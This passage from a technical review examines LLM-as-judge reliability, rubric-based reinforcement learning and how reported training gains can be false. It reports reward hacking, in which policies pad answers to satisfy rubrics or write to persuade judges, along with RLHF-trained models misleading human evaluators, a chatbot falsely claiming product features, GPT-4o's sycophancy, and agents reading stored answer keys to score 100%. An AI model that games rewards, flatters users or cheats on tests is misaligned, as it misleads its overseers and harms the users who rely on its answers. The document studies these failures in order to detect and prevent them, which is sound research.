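Some ranking errors also matter less than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that misranking two poor answers usually does little harm if both score below the policy's current average, because training makes both less likely. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer before finding a better one. They propose a measure of accuracy that ignores ranking errors if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four starting policies, this measure usually predicted training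 gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

### Ties in the training reward

In the extreme case of low variance, all the answers in a GRPO group have equal rewards and the prompt provides no reward signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving judges a finer response form reduces this problem. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The researchers used the resulting scores to train two small Qwen models, with eight answers per question.

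Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, and the share of questions with eight equal rewards in seven of those settings. Policies trained on ratings had higher average test scores than policies trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence for ratings overall, but the result depended on the judge. Ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of eight with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

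GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the true-or-false verdicts, which usually trained the worse policy. The ratings were also more consistent when Zhang and colleagues repeated them, so fewer ties may not be the only reason the ratings worked better.

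Checking all the criteria in a single judge call, instead of one call per criterion, saves money but can bring the ties back. It increased the share of tied pairs in seven of eight settings and gave better policies in only six of 16 comparisons.

The two tie rates measure different problems. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but GRPO can still learn from the two lower scores. Best-of-n would have to choose at random among the six highest.

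### What to measure before training

A developer can test a few candidate judges on answers from the policy they plan to train. They draw several answers to each prompt, then have every judge both rate the answers and compare them in pairs. An answer's comparison score is its average result against the other answers. People or a reference judge should also judge the same answers in both formats, because a reference that only gives ratings could favour judges that rate.

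| Measure | How to calculate it | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | Subtract each prompt's average from the judge's scores and the reference scores, then correlate the differences | Whether the judge can rank answers to the same prompt |
| Tie rate | Count the pairs with equal scores, the prompts with a tie for first place and the prompts on which all answers tie | How often selection is random or training gets no signal |
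| Recovery | Compare the judge's choices with random and perfect choices, breaking ties at random | How much of the possible best-of-n gain the judge achieves |

Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to achieve half the possible gain in best-of-four. This is only a rough guide, because by the same estimates a correlation of 0.17 should be enough for 25% of the possible gain, but GPT-5 achieved only 21.0% with a correlation of 0.27.

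A small sample may not be enough to tell two similar judges apart. With 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval for GPT-5's within-prompt correlation was about ±0.03. With 500 prompts it would be about ±0.1, so judges with correlations of 0.27 and 0.35 could easily rank in the opposite order in a second sample.

For reinforcement learning, the developer should also check how much the rewards vary among answers to the same prompt and do a short training run with each of the leading candidates. Repeating the measurements on answers from the trained checkpoints will show whether each candidate still ranks answers well after the policy has started to change.

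## Policies trained on rubric scores and judged without the rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score in ways that make its answers worse, even though a list of specific checks should leave it less room to exploit a judge's tastes than one overall verdict would. The clearest case so far of a gain becoming a loss without the rubric comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a policy on medical rubrics with an accurate training judge. Three stronger judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

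### The same panel with and without the rubric

The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own machine-written rubric. For each criterion k, with weight w_k, the training judge records g_k = 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The reward is:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

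A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks a fault the policy gets credit for avoiding. In these datasets every weight was positive, so the formula reduces to the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A fault lowers the score only if one of the criteria rules it out.

Answer B to the egg question shows what this can miss. It meets all three criteria and scores 1.0, and it would still score 1.0 with three more rambling paragraphs and a false claim that eggs boiled for over 11 minutes are poisonous. With a fourth criterion of weight −3 for false claims, the longer answer would score 10/13, or 0.77.

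In both medicine and science, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference judges were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On single criteria, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority 92% of the time in both domains. The weak judge agreed 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science.

For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the paper also counts the panel's majority verdicts on the 432 of 500 test prompts where neither method gave a tie.

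| | Starting model preferred without the rubric | Trained policy preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model preferred with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained policy preferred with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

Without the rubric, the panel changed its preference from the trained policy to the starting model on 304 prompts, or 70%. If the two sets of verdicts had been unrelated but had the same totals, about 307 would have changed this way. Whether an answer won with the rubric therefore barely predicts whether it won without it.

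Each panel member judged the answers without the rubric. They saw both answers together, in both orders, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
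| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges preferred the starting model on 68% to 73% of prompts. The trained policy also lost in the other three runs, but ratings fell less with the strong training judge. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the time.

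### What the rubric weights reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics reward added content and rarely penalise faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", account for 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, such as one forbidding medically incorrect statements, account for 8.6%.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The presence-based criteria account for 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points of the 13.5-point rise in the total score. Failing every absence-based criterion would have lost the policy only 0.086 × 51.6 = 4.4 points, so the reward did little to discourage it from adding content that those criteria penalize.

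Criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, show the largest change. The share that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were wrong was no higher (−0.01). The panel scores correctness by the number of wrong claims, giving a 3 for three or four and a 1 for five or more, so an answer can lose points by making more claims at the same error rate. The fall of 0.85 therefore doesn't show that the policy's individual claims became less reliable.

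These correlations don't establish the cause, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the incentive directly by editing an untrained model's answers and rescoring them. On medical questions, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the rubric score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the answer's key advice lowered the score by only 0.9. A plain paraphrase changed it by 1.1, so the effect of deleting the advice can't be distinguished from the effect of rewording.

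### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A policy can also exploit a judge that credits criteria the answer does not meet. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this separately by keeping the rubric fixed and changing only the judge. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

With the weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine with the weak judge, the share rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

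The false credits were of three types, all about equally common. The judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, inferred a statement that the answer did not make, or accepted a related but different point. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly reports that a judge can keep crediting a criterion after the supporting text is no longer in the answer. The mix of types hardly changed during training, which suggests that the policy produced more of the same errors rather than new ones. False credits can also become a larger share of new credits because real improvements become scarcer.

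As an outside check, the researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training judge | Start | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 21.4 | 29.3 (step 200) | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 21.4 | 31.9 (step 350) | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak judge lost about 19% of its gain after the peak, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. The paper's text gives the loss as 25%, which doesn't match its table.

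But a HealthBench score is also a rubric score. When the panel judged the strong-judge policy's HealthBench answers without a rubric, it preferred the starting model on 57% of the 718 prompts without ties, and the average overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. An evaluator who used a new judge, new prompts and physician-written rubrics would have seen a ten-point gain and missed this loss.

The reversal is much weaker on HealthBench than on the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence-based criteria. This balance could affect verdicts from judges who used the rubric, but not from judges who never saw it. The milder verdicts are more likely due to length, because answers grew to 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts.

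### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in rubric scores in *Rubric Dropout*, a second study from Scale AI. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers against the same full rubrics. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when the training score came from a learned reward model instead of a written rubric.

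The proposed remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Over many steps, the average direction of training is the same as with the full rubric, up to a constant. But an answer that beats the others on only one criterion gets a much noisier reward than an answer that is better on many, and a shortcut that satisfies a single criterion is no longer rewarded every time.

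| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

These are the reference judge's scores. Dropout makes little difference to the peak and mainly slows the later decline. In science, the policies trained with dropout still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score than dropping none. Each setting had only one run, so the differences of one or two points in medicine could be chance.

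Both judges in this study used the rubric, so its results concern errors in applying the criteria and can't show whether dropout also helps when the criteria leave something out. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They trained a Qwen3-4B policy on rubrics for chat and tested it by comparison on Arena-Hard v2.0. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8, then averaged 67.4 over steps 400 to 600 while the rubric score kept rising. With half the criteria dropped, the late average was 69.5.

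Changing the weighting worked better. They sorted the criteria into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, compared answers on each group of criteria separately, and then averaged the groups equally. The late average rose to 72.5. Under the ordinary reward, scores on conciseness criteria had fallen steadily as the total rose, because criteria with larger weights had more influence on the reward.

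### Where the reversal does not appear

In that chat experiment, the policy lost part of its gain but stayed ahead of its starting model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the best check on how general the reversal is, because it covers four kinds of task with three training runs for each. Two judges who did not see the rubric compared a trained Qwen3-4B policy with its starting model. The paper reports shares of decided pairs, and the table below converts its counts into the trained policy's win rates.

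| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39.2% | 14.5% |
| Science | 93.2% | 27.3% |
| Dialogue | 65.5% | 53.1% |
| Writing | 98.7% | 93.7% |

The medical reversal holds up with a different policy, different judges and three runs. Both judges prefer the trained policy to its starting model in dialogue and writing, but in science the result depends entirely on the judge.

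Both judges were given the same science answers, which had become more complete and more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the repetition when it graded that as a separate criterion, passing at most 1% of the trained policy's answers that it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting model's. It still chose the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because it gave more weight to completeness than to brevity. A sign reversal can therefore depend on how one judge weighs two qualities that both judges can detect.

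In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), the gain remained when people judged the answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, then asked 25 machine-learning experts to assess plans for 100 research goals. The experts gave the trained policy's plan the higher overall rating in 70% of annotations, and its plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the others. When asked which plan would lead to better research outcomes, they chose the trained policy's 73.4% of the time. They also judged that its plans met 79.8% of the rubric's criteria, against 73.8% for the others.

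Several features of the training may explain the difference. It penalized plans over 750 words. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost, so a plan got no credit for including something but doing it badly. Goel and colleagues also used a stronger judge to choose the checkpoint at step 100, shortly before that judge's scores began to diverge from the training judge's. They did not test which of these features preserved the gain with human judges.

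Even so, the experts noticed some of the same side effects. They preferred the trained policy's plans only 36.4% of the time for feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps, and 43.7% of the time for clarity.

A comparison judged without the rubric can also miss real damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave their training judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Some policies learned to exploit the bias and did worse on the task they had trained for, yet their Arena-Hard scores barely changed.

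### Is the response form responsible?

Mahmoud and colleagues changed both the criteria and the response form. With the rubric, the panel marked a list of facts and features as present or absent. Without it, the panel rated two answers side by side on general qualities, including conciseness and relevance. The instructions for this comparison also required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. LLM judges often favour longer answers in comparisons, and these instructions discourage that preference. Simply asking the panel which answer was better might have produced a smaller reversal or none.

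The judges were also all models. The panel's verdicts on individual criteria matched those of medical and science experts about as well as experts match one another, but nobody compared its overall preferences with people's. The disagreement over science answers shows that the lack of this comparison could matter.

Changing the criteria can reverse a gain even if the response form stays the same. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a policy's medical answers rubric scores on two sets of physician-written criteria. The policy's score on HealthBench's full rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on a separate set of consensus criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

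However, the response form matters during training. The same study trained medical policies with several versions of the reward and measured how appropriate their answers were. The last column shows how much of the 28.1-point loss each version avoided.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 54.1 | – |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 0% |
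| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 4% |
| Sum, plus one criterion about answering what was asked | 34.2 | 29% |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 32% |
| Same criteria, one rating from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 38% |
| One rating, plus the added criterion | 44.1 | 64% |

In the version with one rating, the training judge read an identical checklist but gave the whole answer a single score. This changed little besides the training format, from rubric score to rating, and it avoided over a third of the loss. A judge giving one score can decide that missing crucial advice outweighs ten minor mentions, whereas when points are added up, the mentions make up for the omission. The added criterion helped by a similar amount, which supports the explanation that the rubrics left out important faults. Shorter answers made almost no difference, so length alone is not the cause.

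Changing the format helped much less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points of an 11.2-point loss. Even the best version in the table remained 10 points below the untrained model.

An experiment would need to vary the response form separately from the criteria to show how much the form matters in evaluation. One judge would assess the same pairs of answers in four ways.

| | Criteria from the training rubric | General qualities, such as accuracy and relevance |
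|---|---|---|
| Mark each criterion as met or unmet | Matches the training feedback | Changes only the criteria |
| Choose the better answer | Changes only the response form | Changes both |

All four ways of judging would need the same instructions about length. If the trained policy wins in the left column and loses in the right, the criteria are responsible. If it wins in the top row and loses in the bottom, the response form is responsible. People should judge at least a sample of the pairs in all four ways, and the test should cover several training runs, since Mahmoud and colleagues had only one per setting.

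Testing the proposed cause would also require changing the training. One policy would train on the original rubrics and another on the same criteria with much more of the weight on faults to avoid. If the imbalance causes the reversal, the second policy should lose less when judges assess it without the rubric, even if its rubric score rises more slowly. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) makes a related change by adding a precision objective to rubric-based training.

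## Gains that survive a new format and are still false

A gain that holds up in a second format can still be false, because changing the format only exposes errors that differ between the two formats. Suppose a policy's gain has three parts: the real improvement in its answers (Δq), the growth of errors that both formats share (Δs), and the growth of errors specific to comparisons (Δc) or to ratings (Δr):

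$$\text{gain by comparison} = \Delta q + \Delta s + \Delta c \qquad\qquad \text{gain by rating} = \Delta q + \Delta s + \Delta r$$

Subtracting the rating gain from the comparison gain leaves only Δc − Δr, because the real improvement and the errors shared by both formats cancel out. If a policy really improves by 1 point, shared errors add 8 points, and comparisons add another 4, the measured gain is 13 points by comparison and 9 by rating. An evaluator who notices the drop and reports the lower figure still overstates the improvement by 8 points.

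A judge that cannot check an answer is likely to make the same error in different formats. If it accepts a false claim, it will probably reward that claim in both ratings and comparisons.

### A policy that persuaded three judges

The most extreme case is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rate answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings. They used these smaller models as the training judges for policies built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, then had gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge, rate each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

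Most policies trained with judges that did not reason before scoring eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger training judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Using a second judge was enough to expose these false gains, without changing the format.

With some of the training judges that reasoned first, the scores from both judges rose. A training judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers did not predict which of the two patterns followed.

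| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did the policies end with high scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement. The two judges near 86 agreed with gpt-oss-120b equally well but led to opposite results. Unlike the others, the successful judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its ratings. They may have learned its weaknesses along with its standards, in which case a policy that learned to exploit one of these judges would also have learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b.

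One of these policies, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4B reasoning judge, also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where the judge, format and prompts were different. GPT-4.1 judged its creative writing against that of Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave it 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below only o3 (92.4%) among the models the paper lists. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%, slightly above Qwen3-32B.

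But the answers were bad. The researchers read more than 100 of them and found that the policy consistently wrote to persuade the judge rather than to help the user. They then rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about this behaviour, but it still rated the answers highly.

Another Llama policy, trained on comparisons by an 8B reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with answers aimed at the judge. The policy trained on ratings did almost as well on creative writing, even though the evaluation used comparisons. On hard prompts it scored 47 points lower. Matching formats might explain part of that gap, but the training judges also differed in size, and there was only one policy of each kind.

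The result has limits as a warning about benchmarks. The policies built on the two Qwen models did not score as highly on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, so they may share weaknesses that another company's judge would not have. Arena-Hard offers Gemini 2.5 as an alternative default judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

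### Related judges and weak judges

Judges can also favour a policy because it learned from a model like them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define the term as the inflation of a policy's scores when its judge is related to the model that generated its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the resulting students with one another.

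The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge than with the rival student's teacher. For one student with win rates w_own and w_other, it simplifies to:

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - w_{\text{other}}}{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}$$

A student that wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does has a score of 20%. The score is a relative excess, so it equals the gap in percentage points only when the two win rates average 50%, as they do here. The published score is the average for the two students. Averaging matters because one student may really be better, and both judges would then prefer it.

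| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

These figures are for Mistral-7B students and the GPT and Gemini families. The second row's score rose to 22.3% when the training answers were to different prompts, so prompt overlap isn't the cause. But leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both small models that Li and colleagues tested.

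Most of these students learned by imitating whole answers. When the large models only chose between two answers, and the students learned from those choices by DPO, the score was 5.2%. This setup is closer to usual RLHF, where the judge supplies feedback and the policy writes its own answers.

Much of the effect comes from style. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their stylistic habits but keep the content, and leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Ratings might show less leakage than comparisons because they are often less sensitive to style, but the study used only comparisons.

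An unrelated judge does not protect against false gains if it is easy to fool. In Wang's experiments on school mathematics, the judges used for training varied in size and family. The table shows results for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 policy with three judges from its own family. AUC is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Training judge | AUC | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct, start to step 150 |
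|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Even the best judge in the table showed an 11-point gain for a policy that had not improved. It accepted one solution from the larger policy that was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the more accurate judges accepted wrong answers less often by the end of training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Judges from a different model family than the policy were not more reliable. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both from other families, came to accept 76% and 89% of the small policy's wrong answers, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, but they were also less accurate than Qwen2.5-7B to begin with.

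Wang also tested the idea that a judge is safe if it is much more capable than the policy. Contrary to this idea, in one planned comparison the judge in the pair with the larger capability gap was fooled 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy. When choosing a reference judge, it is safer to measure how well each candidate tells the policy's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and to prefer an accurate judge that had no part in producing the training data.

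### When people approve more and the answers are no better

Human evaluators have blind spots too, and a reward model fitted to their judgments can pass these on to the policy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, where the policy had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

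The researchers used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models with three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading questions, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena users' choices between two answers. The third, for programming, was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which approximated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

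People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 programming students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. They also rated how confident they were that each answer was right, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

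| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In programming, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the second row, the format changed from comparisons in the feedback to single answers in the evaluation, but the false gain remained.

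Later work casts doubt on how typical this result is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task saw the passage. The policy saw only the opening of the passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore teach the policy little except how to sound convincing, because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it.

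They reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but went back to the incomplete passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or the human evaluation.

The original researchers defended their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that people with limited time cannot check long documents either, and that many companies also cut their training inputs short. Both sides accept that optimizing for approval can reward misleading answers. The experiment is good evidence that approval can rise without correctness when the reward can't depend on the facts, but weak evidence that this happens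 in ordinary RLHF.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar split between satisfaction and results in simulated shopping. A chatbot could see the features of three products and advised a customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, who could not. The simulated customer chose the better of two conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these choices. They then measured satisfaction on a five-point scale, along with what the customer got out of the purchase:

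- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that did not meet the stated requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid, for buying one that did

A customer who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 gets a purchase score of 0.8. During training, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution they wanted. The training feedback came from comparisons rather than ratings, so this false gain also survived a change of format.

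Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer see how the purchase turned out before choosing between conversations. The question was as subjective as before, but the customer now had the information to answer it well. With this change, training raised both satisfaction and the purchase score, and a study with human participants also found that this version of the chatbot improved both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

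The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The update made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The assessment did not isolate the effect of the new reward.

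Before release, the company ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new model. These tests can track simple ratings (thumbs up or down), comparisons between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The results suggested users liked the new model, and offline evaluations also generally looked good.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. A shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, adds that the company would revise its training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy.

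In a similar experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on this reward and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts per version. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. These increases are relative, and only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the larger one is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

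Helpfulness and safety scores from two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' choices between answers, fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell more with the higher weight. The second format did show a drop here, but the judges and the question were also different, and either difference could explain it. When Han and colleagues read the answers, the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and the model began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" when pushed too far.

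Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. The score therefore predicted hearts very well, but the correlation doesn't show whether hearts are a good measure of answer quality.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that users' reactions reveal false gains. It found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where there were signs that distortion had happened, approval was well below average for distorted value judgements and actions, but above average for distorted beliefs. People may later regret acting on a chatbot's advice, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to mark the answer down.

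### Checks that do not ask for a preference

The most direct check is to test the model on tasks whose answers a program or an expert can verify. This check exposed the false gains in the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Wang. The evaluator should also test the starting model, using the same settings for generating answers. After 50 training steps with the 3B judge, Wang's larger policy gained 23 points when it sampled answers at random, but only 3.5 when it always chose the most likely next word. Training had mostly made its random samples resemble the answers it already gave when choosing the most likely next word. Reporting both figures keeps readers from mistaking this change for a new ability.

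The evaluator can use the same tasks to test the judge. The evaluator takes questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, and counts how often the judge approves each set of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues calculated their false positive rates this way. If the rate rose after training, the policy has become more convincing when it is wrong, and the judge's other verdicts on it deserve less trust.

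Verified tasks can still show false gains if the policy can reach the answers or the tests are too easy to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated systems for improving prompts in which agents scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, a wrong label led the system to delete correct rules so that it would agree with the label. These are one engineer's observations on small test sets, but the remedies are easy to apply. Evaluators can keep the answers out of the policy's reach and include a few impossible tasks, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Code should be checked against the full set of tests, because some of the trained policy's programs in the study by Wen and colleagues passed every test the human evaluators wrote and still failed the official ones.

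Few open-ended answers are simply right or wrong, but most contain checkable claims. The evaluator lists the factual claims in each answer, checks them against a source, and reports both the number of wrong claims per answer and the share of claims that are wrong. Both measures are needed because the number can rise while the share stays about the same, as happened when the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics gave longer answers. The checker, whether a person or a model, needs to see the source, because without it they are in the same position as the reward models that never saw the passage.

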